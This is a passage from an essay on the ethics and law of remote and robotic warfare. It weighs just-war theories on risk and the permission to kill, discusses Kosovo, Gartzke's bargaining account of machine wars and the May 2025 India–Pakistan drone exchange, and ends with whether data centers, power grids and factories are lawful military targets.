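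These figures also raise a problem for Kahn. By August 2012, American deaths had reached 1,961 in Afghanistan and 4,422 in Iraq. If the permission to kill varies with risk, American soldiers in Iraq had very little of it in April 2003 and regained it when insurgents learned to build better roadside bombs. It would be strange if an insurgent's skill with explosives gave American soldiers a right to shoot that they had previously lacked. Nobody knows how much risk is enough to permit killing, either. Rosen, in *The Morality of Force in Asymmetric Warfare*, makes a similar criticism of Walzer's followers in general, who propose different moral rules for conventional and lopsided wars without convincingly explaining when to switch between them.

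Kahn also claims that fighters on the weaker side who cannot reach enemy soldiers will look for someone they can reach, usually civilians. Suzy Killmister, whom Henriksen and Ringsmose quote in their article on the discomfort that drones cause, sets out the choices of a state under attack from remote weapons. With no soldiers to shoot at on the battlefield, it can surrender, attack the enemy's civilians, or attack those civilians who take part in the war effort from home. Neither Kahn nor Killmister needs to excuse terrorism to predict what people do when the permitted targets are out of reach.

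The evidence for the prediction is thin. Olsthoorn reports that a Pakistani Taliban commander claimed to gain three or four suicide bombers from every drone strike, most of them relatives of the victims, but a commander has reason to exaggerate his recruitment. Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington before the United States had fired a missile from a drone at anyone. But it had bombed an American warship, the USS Cole, less than a year earlier, so it did attack military targets when it could reach them. The prediction is plausible for a state that would prefer to fight soldiers and can't find any, but it explains less about groups that chose to attack civilians from the start.

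### What policing would require

Kahn concludes that the stronger side should act like the police. Simpson, who has some sympathy for Kahn, objects that the stronger side may be the aggressor. If a superpower invaded a poor neighbour, then under Kahn's account the invaders would be police and the defenders criminals. The invaders would only have to show more restraint, even though they had no right to use force in the first place.

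Simpson's other objection applies even when the stronger side is in the right. If a weak state massed its army near the border and planned to attack, a stronger side acting like police could not strike the camp. It would have to wait for the attack or go in and make arrests, and either would put its people in danger. But it was only supposed to act like police because its people were in no danger, so doing so would remove the reason for doing so. A weaker army that expects to lose also does not always submit to arrest, and a long fight between one side making arrests and another waging war could kill more people than a short battle.

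Simpson thinks that better technology might remove the objection. The chapter is about enhanced soldiers, who might be so hard to hurt that they could safely arrest enemy fighters. The argument fits ground robots better. If they could take prisoners without endangering anyone on the stronger side, as Wood imagines, Kahn's demand would no longer be self-defeating. A Predator drone could never do this. The Ukrainian robots that took prisoners in July 2025 did part of it, but only after blowing up the dugout. The demand for restraint therefore grows as machines become better able to take prisoners, which on present evidence they can do only sometimes.

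### The revisionist reply

Many philosophers now reject Kahn's starting point. Jeff McMahan, the most influential of these revisionists, denies that soldiers on the two sides are moral equals. If you fight back against an unjustified attack, your attacker does not gain a right to hit you in self-defence. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* sets out this argument and notes that Walzer accepts something similar in peacetime. In Walzer's example, a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun cannot plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. McMahan sees no reason to treat an invading soldier differently. He and Walzer disagree partly about whether war has a morality of its own. Walzer lets the conventions of war differ considerably from the morality of ordinary life, while McMahan holds that the deep morality is the same in both, as *Limiting the Killing in War*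 puts it.

On McMahan's account, people become liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat, so who may be killed does not depend on whether both sides face equal risk. Facing terrible danger does not permit an invader to kill the people defending their country, and a defender does not lose permission to kill by being safe. A police marksman who shoots a kidnapper to save a hostage is usually quite safe, and few people would think better of the shot if the kidnapper had been able to shoot back. Strawser, who argues that commanders must spare their soldiers useless risks, applies this view to remotely operated aircraft, which he thinks change the killer's distance from the target but not who may be killed.

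Simpson replies that a version of the paradox survives even here, because McMahan allows killing only to stop a threat, and the enemy may hardly threaten a side that is strong enough. But the marksman's case shows that the threat may be to somebody else. An enemy who can no longer hurt the other side's soldiers may still be able to massacre villagers. Simpson's point does hold when enemy soldiers can no longer endanger anyone, including the people the war is meant to protect. Killing them would then be unnecessary, and McMahan's account rules it out.

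One problem for the revisionist view is that soldiers often cannot tell whether their own side is in the right. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria thought that subjects who were in doubt must fight, because a state would be in grave danger if its ruler had to convince each of them first. Robert Nozick answered that a soldier is responsible for finding out. Lazar raises a deeper problem, which he calls the responsibility dilemma. If slight responsibility for an unjust war is enough to make a person liable to be killed, then many taxpayers and workers are liable too. If only serious responsibility is enough, then many frightened conscripts are not liable, and even a just army would wrong many of the people it killed.

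Machines make Lazar's dilemma harder because they remove conscripts, whom most people agree soldiers may shoot, and leave programmers, engineers and factory workers as the possible targets, whose status is far less settled. They also weaken part of Walzer's excuse for soldiers. A conscript in a trench kills partly because someone is trying to kill him, while a drone operator in a quiet city has more time to think about whether the war is just, though a state can conscript operators too.

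### Renic on snipers and bombers

The political scientist Neil Renic takes a position between Kahn's and the revisionists'. He agrees that risk matters but assesses it across the whole force. Paul Vicars, then a fellow at the US Air War College, reviews Renic's 2020 book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*. The book's central idea is structural reciprocal risk, the danger that one side's forces taken together pose to the other's. On this view, soldiers may attack a barracks or supply convoy that threatens nobody at that moment, because it belongs to a force that does.

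Renic argues that all the main theories depend on this structure. Walzer's depends on it because soldiers lose their protection as members of a threatening class. McMahan's does because fighters who threaten nobody are hard to hold responsible for a threat. It also matters to contractarians, who see the rules of war as a bargain in which each side may kill the other's soldiers and, in return, both leave civilians alone. A side that cannot reach any soldiers gains nothing from that bargain, which is perhaps the clearest explanation of why Kahn expects the weaker side to attack civilians.

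Renic compares drones with two older ways of killing in relative safety. Soldiers have long felt uneasy about snipers, whose victims cannot shoot back and may not know that anyone is there. But a sniper works near the front, where the enemy can hunt him, and he belongs to an army whose other members are exposed. Bombing raised the same discomfort, because a man with a rifle can do nothing to an aircraft high above him. But bomber crews ran enormous risks in many wars. Olsthoorn notes that British airmen kept flying over Germany in the Second World War although they knew they had only a slim chance of surviving a tour.

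Armed forces came to accept both, and Renic expects them to accept drones too as a matter of professional honour. The moral difficulty begins when a state fights with drones alone, because the enemy cannot reach anyone in its force. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, in an abstract reprinted in International Law Reporter's *Ohlin* (2016), sees the whole history of weapons as an effort to kill while exposing the operator as little as possible. Renic can accept that history and still say that going from little risk to none changes the moral position.

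Drones do not remove all risk to the side that uses them. Walzer notes that it takes about 170 people to maintain drones and get them into the air, and that these people work at bases fairly near the targets. An enemy could attack them there, although Walzer knew of no actual attacks.

Vicars objects that the rules of war do not define what war is. If a drone-only campaign is not a war, the rules are intact, and the mistake lies with the officials who appeal to them. Vicars adds that officials under President Obama did not really do this. They justified strikes by saying that particular people posed a direct and significant threat, which is closer to the reasoning of the police. So Vicars, who sets out to criticise Renic, ends up near Kahn's conclusion that a campaign with no risk on one side needs a separate justification for each killing.

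The two also disagree about what safety does to the people who kill. Renic thinks it dehumanises the weaker side, citing American policy, remarks by policymakers and the experience of a drone force airman. Vicars thinks this is too little evidence to show that drone crews kill more wantonly than other soldiers. Olsthoorn cites research on British Reaper crews by Peter Lee, a former air force chaplain. Lee found that the crew of a Tornado jet flying low over an enemy may be more detached than a drone crew far away.

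There is better evidence that governments have changed the rules they apply. According to a 2012 New York Times report that Walzer discusses, the Obama administration counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant, which made it much easier to call the civilian toll proportionate. A man's age and sex are not evidence that he threatens anybody or is responsible for anything, so neither Walzer nor a revisionist could count him as liable on that basis. Renic warns that other states may copy drone-only campaigns and use them against anyone they choose to label a criminal.

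### Kosovo, 1999

The war over Kosovo is the usual test case, because it came close to the situation that Kahn describes. From March to June 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking and expelling ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. For much of the campaign NATO aircraft stayed above about 15,000 feet (roughly 4,600 metres), where shoulder-fired missiles and light guns could not reach them. Kaempf calls it the first American war with no American combat deaths. The bombing killed about 500 civilians, according to Olsthoorn.

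American pilots faced some risk over Kosovo, even though none died in combat. Yugoslav missile crews shot down two American aircraft, and rescue teams got both pilots out. The risk was very small compared with the risk to a Yugoslav soldier, but a theory that requires only *some* mutual danger would have to count Kosovo as a war.

The campaign raises separate moral questions about the soldiers NATO killed and about the civilians. McMahan's account seems to me more convincing on the soldiers.

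Yugoslav soldiers and police posed little danger to NATO's pilots but a grave danger to the Albanians. Ruth Wedgwood, a law professor, records in *Propositions on the Law of War after the Kosovo Campaign* that they forced 740,000 people from their villages and over the border after the bombing began. It is hard to believe that NATO could permissibly attack these forces only if they had a better chance of killing its pilots.

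McMahan's reply does not cover the civilians under the bombs, who were responsible for nothing. Here the complaint is about risk transfer, a term Olsthoorn takes from the sociologist Martin Shaw. Shaw argues that Western armed forces try to strike without losing their own people, and that this usually moves the danger onto the local population. About 35 percent of the bombs and missiles used over Yugoslavia were guided. The military ethicist Martin Cook commented that they would have been more precise still if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. On 14 April NATO pilots mistook a column of refugees near Djakovica, many of them on tractors, for a military convoy and bombed it, killing about 70 people. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal found no crime in this, but thought that the crews could have benefited from flying lower.

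Walzer's rule for such cases is stricter than the traditional one. He says it is too easy merely not to intend civilian deaths, and that soldiers must also try to reduce them, accepting some risk to themselves within limits. A widely accepted principle forbids attacks that lower the risk to one's own soldiers by raising the risk to civilians. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher suggests dropping this principle, according to *Drones in Theory and in Practice* in the Toronto Review of Books.

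Some invented figures show where the two differ. Suppose that flying high would kill 500 civilians and no aircrew, while flying low would kill 400 civilians and 20 aircrew. If the aircraft fly high, five more civilians die for each airman saved. Someone who counts every life equally would fly low, and Walzer would probably agree unless 20 deaths exceeded his limits on the risk soldiers must accept. Kasher's position would allow flying high. If flying low would instead kill 480 civilians and 20 aircrew, the total is 500 either way, and the question becomes whether soldiers must give civilians' safety more weight than their own. Commanders don't have such figures, and McMahan remarks that doctrines about these trade-offs deal with probabilities that nobody can know even approximately.

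NATO also left the people it was fighting for at risk. Aircraft at high altitude could not stop police from emptying a village, but ground troops might have. Kahn called riskless warfare in pursuit of human rights a moral contradiction, since a state that intervenes because all lives matter equally should not value its own soldiers' lives so much more. NATO's governments would probably answer that their voters would not have supported a bloodier campaign, and that the alternative was to do nothing. Even if that is true, it explains why the aircraft flew so high but does not justify it.

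Unmanned aircraft could ease the problem. Olsthoorn points out that a drone can fly lower and more slowly than a crewed jet because nobody is aboard, and can watch a target for longer, so it may reduce the danger to both civilians and aircrew. Insisting on crewed aircraft would then endanger more people on both sides just to prove the pilots' courage. But this applies only when the drone replaces a crewed attack. If there would otherwise be no attack, as with many strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, the drone increases the danger to civilians.

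### Machines against people, and mixed wars

In the attack on the school in Kupiansk, the Ukrainian drivers sat in a city far from the front, where the Russians inside the school could not harm them. Kahn need not object, because Russia's army was killing Ukrainian soldiers every day, so the mutual danger that Kaempf and Renic look for existed in the war as a whole, though not in that building. Walzer would permit the attack and would also permit a similar Russian attack on Ukrainian soldiers. McMahan would permit only the Ukrainian one, because Russia is the invader. The war paradigm also permits the drone strike that killed the last man as he crawled out, provided that he was neither surrendering nor helpless, whereas police would have had to try to arrest him.

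The crews of the boats in the Caribbean, by contrast, had no army behind them that could strike back, so Kahn and Renic would both demand the standard of policing. The revisionists would ask what the crews were responsible for, and carrying drugs is very different from the kind of threat a kidnapper poses to a hostage.

Mixed wars such as Ukraine's don't remove the permission to kill, because many people on both sides are still exposed to danger. They do change who is in danger. An operator who steers a weapon is a combatant wherever he sits. An attack on him endangers few others if he works from a basement near the front, but if he works from an office in a city, the enemy may still attack him, subject to *in bello* proportionality, and his neighbours share his risk. An army that moves its crews into cities to keep them safe can therefore transfer risk to its own civilians.

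### Two machine armies

Reciprocity does not return when both sides have machines, even if neither has an unfair advantage. Kaempf treats some degree of symmetry as a precondition of mutual risk, and two matched machine armies would show that it is not sufficient. Each can destroy the other's equipment, but neither puts any fighters in danger, so the condition that Kahn says licenses killing is absent on both sides.

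A war between machines also needs no permission to kill, since a machine has no right to life that could lapse. Walzer discusses a similar case in the mercenary wars of Renaissance Italy, where recruits were expensive and commanders preferred manoeuvre to battle. According to Machiavelli, only three men died in the great defeat of the Florentines at Zagonara, and they drowned in the mud after falling from their horses. Walzer thinks that settling a political dispute by a fight between willing mercenaries is bad for the people whose fate is being settled, but not for the soldiers. Likewise, fighting with machines removes the soldiers' complaint against war but not that of the people who live on the disputed land.

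It is harder to say whether the machines' operators may be killed. On Walzer's account, people lose their protection by threatening lives, and an operator whose machines attack only other machines threatens none. If the fighting stopped there, killing him would look like murder. In practice his machines clear the way for a further threat, such as an occupying force or an attack on a city, and he is part of that threat. McMahan would again treat the two sides differently. The aggressor's operator is responsible for an unjust threat to other people's land and freedom, and might be liable to attack if nothing milder would stop him, while the defender's operator is not liable at all.

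### When one side runs out of machines

Suppose countries A and B each begin with 1,000 fighting machines. After a month A has 300 left and B has none, but B still has 40,000 soldiers. B cannot reach A's people. Until this point nobody has had to ask whether A may kill anyone. Now A can kill thousands of people at no risk to its own people, and the theories disagree about whether it is allowed to.

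| Account | If A is resisting B's invasion | If A is the invader |
|---|---|---|
| Walzer | A may kill B's soldiers until they surrender or are helpless | The same |
| Kahn | A may kill only to stop an imminent threat, as police may | The same, although A has no right to be there |
| Renic | The usual justification for killing in war is in doubt, because B's force no longer endangers A's | The same |
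| McMahan | A may kill soldiers who are responsible for a continuing unjust threat, if it is necessary | A may not kill them at all |

Walzer's account is hardest to accept when applied to the invader. It gives A's operators a right to kill people who are defending their homes and cannot hurt them in return. Walzer grants invading soldiers that right because they too are victims, trapped in a war they did not choose. That description fits a conscript under fire much better than an operator who is perfectly safe. Kahn and Renic recognize that the operators' safety changes the situation, but they would object almost as strongly if B had invaded A and its soldiers still held A's villages.

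If A is the defender, the most important question is whether B's soldiers are still a danger to anyone. Soldiers occupying a village are, and A may attack them, but soldiers retreating without machines, and with no more on the way, may no longer be a danger. A can also risk waiting for an answer to an offer of surrender, whereas an army of frightened soldiers in the same position might have to shoot first.

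B's leaders, meanwhile, have the three choices Killmister describes. They can surrender, try to attack A's operators, engineers and factories, or try to attack A's civilians. A month of fighting in which nobody died would then have left people in A's cities as the only targets B could reach.

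## Whether a contest between machines can end a war

In the example of the two countries, B lost all its machines in a month but still had 40,000 soldiers, its cities and whatever it had gone to war over. The hope that machine combat will replace killing depends on B giving up at that point. Long before robots, people had a similar hope that a few chosen fighters could decide a war for everyone else.

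### Wars settled by champions

The philosopher Matthew Beard recalls proposing, as a child, that countries settle a war with a chess match. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whose 1625 treatise helped found international law, took a similar idea seriously. In the chapter *On Doubtful Causes* he lists three ways for states to settle a dispute without fighting: negotiation, arbitration and drawing lots. He treats single combat as closely related to drawing lots. Advocates of single combat reasoned that two people could risk their lives to decide a quarrel that would otherwise kill thousands, and Grotius cites Greek, Roman and Frankish precedents.

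According to the eighteenth-century Genevan jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui in *Of those things, which ought to precede war*, Grotius thought that a sovereign could permit combat between champions to prevent something worse, but that the champions could not innocently volunteer to risk their lives in it. Burlamaqui agrees with critics who replied that this argument would forbid anyone to risk his life in any fight.

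Robot champions would remove Grotius's objection, since they have no lives to risk, but they would leave a difficulty that Burlamaqui raises. A state that loses an ordinary battle can raise another army, and may win the third battle after losing two, so it is unclear why it should let one combat decide its liberty and safety. Burlamaqui answers that it should do so only as the lesser evil, when it has no prospect of ending the war well by other means.

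In the old stories of wars settled by champions, the losers tend to go back on the agreement. The Roman historian Livy tells in *Ab urbe condita* how the leader of Alba Longa, a city near Rome, warned the Romans that if their armies wore each other out, a neighbouring people would attack them both. He asked for a way to decide, without much bloodshed, which city would rule the other. Each side chose three brothers to fight, and only one of the six, a Roman, survived. Alba submitted, but its leader was soon plotting against Rome, and the Romans destroyed the city.

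Cooper and Cooper, in *Combat of Champions*, retell Herodotus's story of 300 Spartans who fought 300 Argives over the town of Thyraea in 546 BC, though they wonder whether it is a tall story. In his account, two Argives and one Spartan survived. The Argives ran home to announce that they had won, while the Spartan stayed on the field and stripped the enemy dead. Both cities claimed victory, and their full armies then fought the battle that the contest was meant to prevent.

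### Conquering and compelling

The political scientist Erik Gartzke explains in his 2019 article why robot champions would probably do no better. He distinguishes between two things violence can do, conquer and compel. A mugger who knocks a man unconscious and goes through his pockets has conquered him. A mugger who demands the money is compelling his victim, even if he also hits him, because the victim still decides whether to hand it over. States can conquer land, property and people, but they have to compel a neighbour to change a policy, such as its support for rebels.

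When A destroys B's robots, it has not yet taken the land, and B has not yet agreed to anything. The victory matters only if it lets A then seize what it wants or gives B a reason to concede.

### Capability and resolve

Gartzke thinks B will seldom have such a reason, because the two sides can learn only some things from a fight between robots. In the bargaining model, governments may fight because they disagree about who would win (which Gartzke calls capability) or because each is unsure how much loss the other will accept (resolve). Fighting settles the matter when both sides have learned enough to agree on what further fighting would bring.

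Two sides can learn a good deal about each other's capability from a battle between robots. In the earlier case, each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, and no deal was possible because A put its own chance of winning at 0.6 while B put A's chance at 0.4. If A's machines do well and B comes to accept that 0.6 was right, B will concede up to 0.65, and both sides would accept any share for A between 0.55 and 0.65. If the two governments disagreed only about whose machines were better, a robot battle could end the war without killing anyone.

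The two sides learn much less about each other's resolve. Suppose A does not know whether B values a disputed island at 10 or at 100, and B has an even chance of winning a fight for it. If B would lose the equivalent of 20 by fighting, mostly in soldiers' lives, it will fight only if it values the island at 100, because half of 10 is less than 20. By fighting, B shows that it values the island highly, and A may decide to leave the island alone. If B can send robots and lose only 2, it will fight in either case, and A learns nothing about how much B values the island.

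Gartzke allows that any costly act reveals some resolve, so a war between robots could reveal it if the equipment were expensive compared with the stakes. But armies replace soldiers with machines partly to make fighting cheaper. Each government can also estimate fairly well what the other's machines cost, so they could have struck a bargain that accounted for those losses. If they fight anyway, they probably disagree about something that knowing the cost of the machines does not resolve.

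He illustrates the difference with "A Taste of Armageddon", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*. Two planets have found real war too destructive, so computers simulate the attacks and calculate who would have died. Those citizens then report to "disintegration booths" to be killed, while the buildings stay standing. Such a war would show how many deaths each planet will accept, but not which planet would win a real war. A war between robots could help show which side would win, but not how many deaths either side would accept.

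Gartzke doubts that the planets' arrangement could last. Each would want to keep its most useful citizens out of the booths and to tamper with the computers. They would also quarrel over how to program the simulation, since its assumptions would determine who died. If they could agree on these things, they would already agree on how the war would go and could skip it. An agreement to let robots settle a war would face a similar problem, because nobody could make the loser honour it.

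### The power to hurt

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, which can take something without anyone's consent, from the power to hurt, which compels people by influencing their choices. States often show that power by using some of it, but the damage already done does not make people comply. They comply because they expect more damage and think they can avoid it by giving in.

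In a war between machines, A can threaten to destroy more of B's robots only while B has some left. After that, A must threaten something else, such as occupying B's land, wrecking its industry or killing its people. In the 2018 slides *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke distinguishes two kinds of war between automated armies. In the limited kind, only robots fight, and the side with the better robots wins. In the unlimited kind, the two sides kill civilians, and the winner is whichever side persuades the other to quit, which may not be the side with the better robots.

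Gartzke expects a limited war to turn into an unlimited one, because a side that is losing at one kind of fighting is better off trying another. Like Kahn, he expects a loser that cannot reach enemy soldiers to attack civilians, who may matter more to the winner's government than any number of machines. The winner is tempted to do the same if the loser refuses to concede, so Gartzke predicts that automation will make both sides less reluctant to attack civilians.

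Gartzke's historical evidence comes from wars in which people fought. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States bombed Iraq for more than five weeks with very few losses of its own, but Saddam Hussein kept his troops in Kuwait until a ground army drove them out. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States hoped that bombers would spare them the slaughter of the trenches. When crews could not hit particular factories, the Allies turned to bombing whole cities. Gartzke adds that Japan's leaders went on preparing to resist while their industry lay in ruins, and changed course only after two atomic bombs were dropped.

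These cases support the claim that destroying equipment often fails to force an enemy to give in, though the bombing of Iraq surely helped make the ground war short. They are weaker evidence that killing civilians succeeds. Allied raids killed hundreds of thousands of German civilians, and Germany fought on until enemy armies overran it. Japan fought on after dozens of its cities were burned before Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union declared war on it between the two atomic bombs. Losing governments may well be tempted to attack civilians, but they have little reason from the record to expect it to work.

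Gartzke also predicts that machine wars will be more frequent and less decisive. Governments will use force more readily when they have little to lose, and losers will have lost only equipment, so they will rebuild and try again. He imagines rivals skirmishing more or less continuously with remotely operated weapons, each hoping the other will back down first, with some risk that a skirmish will escalate.

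The prediction about how often wars will happen is less certain than the prediction that they will be indecisive, which does not depend on how many there are. Gartzke himself argues that when everyone can see who would win, the weaker side will give way without fighting, so new technology mainly changes where states fight and what they fight over. A strong state might then stop fighting over its central interests, which nobody would dare to challenge, and start fighting in places it used to think were not worth a soldier's life.

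### When the loser might accept the result

After losing its robots, B should decide whether to fight another round by comparing what it can expect to gain with what it would lose by fighting. The robots are gone whatever B does, so their price no longer matters.

| B's situation | Value of the prize to B | Chance of winning the next round | Expected gain | Cost of the next round | B's best choice |
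|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large stakes, cheap machines | 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 5 | Rebuild and fight |
| Small stakes | 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 5 | Concede |
| Large stakes, machines that are hard to replace | 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 40 | Concede |
| Large stakes, but A already holds the land | 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 5 | Concede |

Gartzke most readily accepts that a contest between machines can end a war when the stakes are small. He thinks the loser will concede only if the issue is not critical to it, and may then give up only a modest part of what the winner wanted. Two states might settle the ownership of an empty reef this way. But few governments would have sent many soldiers to die for such a reef, so machine combat saves the fewest lives in the disputes it is best able to settle.

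Heavy losses of equipment could settle something larger if B could not replace its machines for years. But governments don't like to risk such machines. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany spent enormous sums on battleships, then kept them mostly in port because they were too valuable to lose. Gartzke suggests that if robot forces became equally precious, states might go back to sending people, or might be deterred from fighting altogether. Losing machines that a government is happy to risk will not change its mind. Losing millions of cheap drones might, since a country could use them up faster than it could build them, but the winner would have to stop the loser from building more.

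The remaining condition is a defeat that leaves territory open. A then does not need to compel B, because it can take the land and leave B to find a way to get it back. Gartzke expects automation to make this kind of conquest attractive again, and in *Democracy and Robots* he warns of a second colonial era. Controlling a population takes many soldiers, and this need helped end the European empires. Robots could do the patrolling at a much lower cost.

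Present evidence suggests that robots cannot yet take and hold territory without soldiers. Ukrainian robots led the way in Operation Vivaldi, but infantry still had to ride in and hold the ground. An occupation by robots would also be bloodless only where nobody lived, because any inhabitants would be under the robots' rule and might resist. The losing side would be conceding because its people were now exposed to the winning side's machines, so the war would have ended through a threat to people rather than the contest between machines alone.

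The table also leaves out B's other options. B might send its 40,000 soldiers or attack A's cities if it thought either gave it a better chance than rebuilding its robots. Even if the count of machines makes a result look final, it lasts only while B prefers it to these options.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

No war has been fought only by machines, so these conditions have not been tested. For two nights in May 2025, though, India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, attacked each other largely with drones. This was not strictly combat between machines, because people operated the radars, guns and missiles used against the drones, and soldiers were shelling each other in Kashmir throughout.

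The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there on 7 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs what followed and warns that both governments made claims it could not confirm. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft that first day. On the next two nights it sent waves of drones over western and northern India, many of them apparently basic models meant to clutter radar screens. Indian air defences stopped nearly all of them. India replied with drones that home in on radars, and said it had knocked out a radar in Lahore. Pakistan admitted partial damage to some equipment and four wounded soldiers, and its officials reported one civilian death.

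This exchange settled nothing, and it probably did not send a clear message either. Pakistan denied sending any drones until the last night of the crisis, so its public saw India's reply, which India called proportionate, as a new attack.

On the night of 9 May both sides turned to bigger weapons. India struck at least 11 sites with missiles and drones, including an air base so close to Islamabad that the explosions woke people there. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles, most or all of which seem to have missed or been intercepted. An Indian air marshal later said that after "relentless attacks" by drones it had been time to "strike where it would hurt". The Stimson Center sees this as an example of Schelling's logic, with India raising the damage step by step so that Pakistan would expect more.

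The fighting stopped the next day. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had spoken to Pakistan's army chief and apparently persuaded him to seek a ceasefire. Pakistan's director of military operations then tried to reach his Indian counterpart by hotline, and the two agreed terms at 3:30 that afternoon, Indian time. American officials had grown alarmed before the missile strikes because of intelligence they have not described. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* also credits the leaders of China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, while India maintains that the two armies arranged the ceasefire themselves.

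By then far more people had died than the drones are known to have killed. DW reported official tolls of 40 civilians and 11 military personnel in Pakistan, and at least 16 civilians and five military personnel in India, for a total of at least 72. India also says that it killed more than 100 "terrorists". The Stimson Center doubts this, because Pakistan had expected an attack and had been emptying likely targets, but it puts the total death toll at under 200. More than 50 people died in firing near the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the dead in Poonch, a town on the Indian side, included 13-year-old twins, Zain Ali and Urwa Fatima.

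None of the three conditions held. The stakes were high for both governments, the drones were cheap, and neither army tried to seize ground permanently. Gartzke's theory implies that a drone duel in those circumstances would be indecisive, and this one was. It did damage radars, though, which probably made India's later missile strikes easier.

The case fits the theory less well on two points. When the drones failed, both sides escalated against air bases rather than civilians. Many civilians died near the Line of Control, but the two armies had been firing on villages there for decades before either had attack drones, so automation can't explain those deaths. The ceasefire also doesn't seem to have come from the two sides learning which was stronger. Pakistan's army chief seems to have agreed to it before his staff could have known what their missiles had hit. Fear of what might come next,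 including nuclear war, explains the timing better, together with American pressure and perhaps a feeling in Pakistan that it had hit back hard enough.

India and Pakistan both declared victory. International IDEA's *India and Pakistan engage in worst fighting since 1971* (2025) records no further violence up to mid-June, after the two countries agreed to withdraw troops. But Rubio announced that they would also hold talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site, and Indian officials promptly denied it. The dispute over Kashmir remained unresolved, and the Stimson Center expects another crisis.

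## Data centers, power grids and factories as targets

An army that has lost its robots can send more as long as its factories, power stations and computers keep working. Its enemy therefore has a reason to attack what builds and runs the robots, rather than keep shooting down cheap machines. Most of that equipment is far behind the front, and civilians work beside it and depend on it. The evidence on such attacks comes from Russia's war in Ukraine and the 2026 war that the United States and Israel began against Iran, both fought by people as well as machines.

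### What an unmanned force depends on

Remotely operated weapons need operators, whom the enemy may lawfully attack even in a city, and a link between operator and machine. The crew that Tamar Jacoby watched steered its robots over satellite internet, a service that also connects homes and hospitals. Militaries attacked shared links long before drones existed. In 1898, during the war with Spain, the US Navy cut a British company's undersea telegraph cables because they carried Spanish military messages. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) recounts that the company sought compensation and that a tribunal ruled in 1923 that the United States owed it nothing. The company's agreements with Spain had obliged it to carry government messages, which tied its business to Spain's war effort.

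A robot that a person steers needs little computing, but one that finds its own way or recognises targets needs more. Commanders also need more, because drones and satellites send back more pictures and signals than an army's own servers can process. Many armies now rent the extra capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Moffet and Travers, 2026, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*). Since 2021, Amazon and Microsoft have worked with the British Ministry of Defence on StormCloud, a network that connects soldiers and commanders with reconnaissance drones, ships and software that identifies targets. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that data takes time to travel, so an army that needs results quickly prefers computers close to the fighting.

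Robots run on batteries that need recharging, and factories and data centers use far more electricity than robots do. In May 1999 NATO aircraft blacked out most of Serbia by dropping bombs that scattered graphite threads over its power lines. Infantry can fight for a long time without mains electricity, but battery-powered machines would last a few hours unless their owners had generators and fuel.

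Factories may be the most tempting target. If a plant makes 100 attack drones a day and the defenders shoot down 90 percent of them with interceptors costing $4,000 each, the defenders would spend more than $10 million in a month, and 300 drones would still get through. Closing the plant for that month would stop all 3,000. An enemy can't cut off an army's supply of soldiers in a comparable way without attacking the civilians from whom the army recruits.

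Both sides in the Iran war attacked industry. *Iran conflict 2026* (Barton and Niranjan, 2026) reproduces an American picture that purports to show the ruins of a turbine engine plant at Qom. In early April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have struck factories belonging to the Israeli arms maker Rafael, two steel companies in Abu Dhabi and an aluminium plant in Bahrain, according to China Daily (2026). An aluminium plant is several steps away from a weapon, and its metal also goes into window frames. If every step back along the supply chain counted, almost any workplace would become a target.

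### What makes an object a military objective

The law of war divides objects into military objectives, which an army may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. The definition comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but customary law binds them to the same definition. An object must pass both parts:

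- It contributes effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, its location, its use or its purpose.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A tank is a military objective by nature. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) observes that a commercial data center is not obviously military. It becomes a military objective through its use (what an army is doing with it now) or its purpose (what an army is going to do with it). Power stations can also qualify by purpose. In 2000 Ethiopia bombed one at Hirgigo in Eritrea before it began regular operation. The commission that later judged claims from that war accepted the station as a military objective because Eritrea meant it to supply a port with a naval base.

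Just Security's article treats the first part, an effective contribution to military action, as fairly easy to satisfy. A data center that stores intelligence, helps staff plan operations or runs military AI meets it, while one that only keeps personnel files on park rangers does not. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on whether the specific facility is actually serving military operations at the specific moment. A contract between the owner and an army is not enough. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but that does not make every Amazon building a target.

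The second part is more demanding, because the advantage must be concrete and not speculative. Suppose a data center trained a drone's recognition software last year and now only streams films. Bombing the center would not affect the finished software, so the center is a civilian object again.

Whether a site is a lawful target often depends on facts that outsiders cannot check. After Ukraine struck some Russian warehouses, Zelensky said they supplied components for drone production and navigation equipment. Just Security concludes that the warehouses were lawful targets if his claim was true. Otherwise, Ukraine had attacked civilian property.

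On the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether an object is a military target must presume it is civilian, and the Pentagon's law of war manual adopts the same presumption. No rule sets how much doubt should prevent an attack. Just Security lists several relevant factors, including the value of the target, the degree of uncertainty and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. A commander might therefore reasonably strike a suspected missile launcher in an empty desert on evidence too weak to justify striking a suspected military computer in a building that serves a hospital.

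### Counting the civilian part

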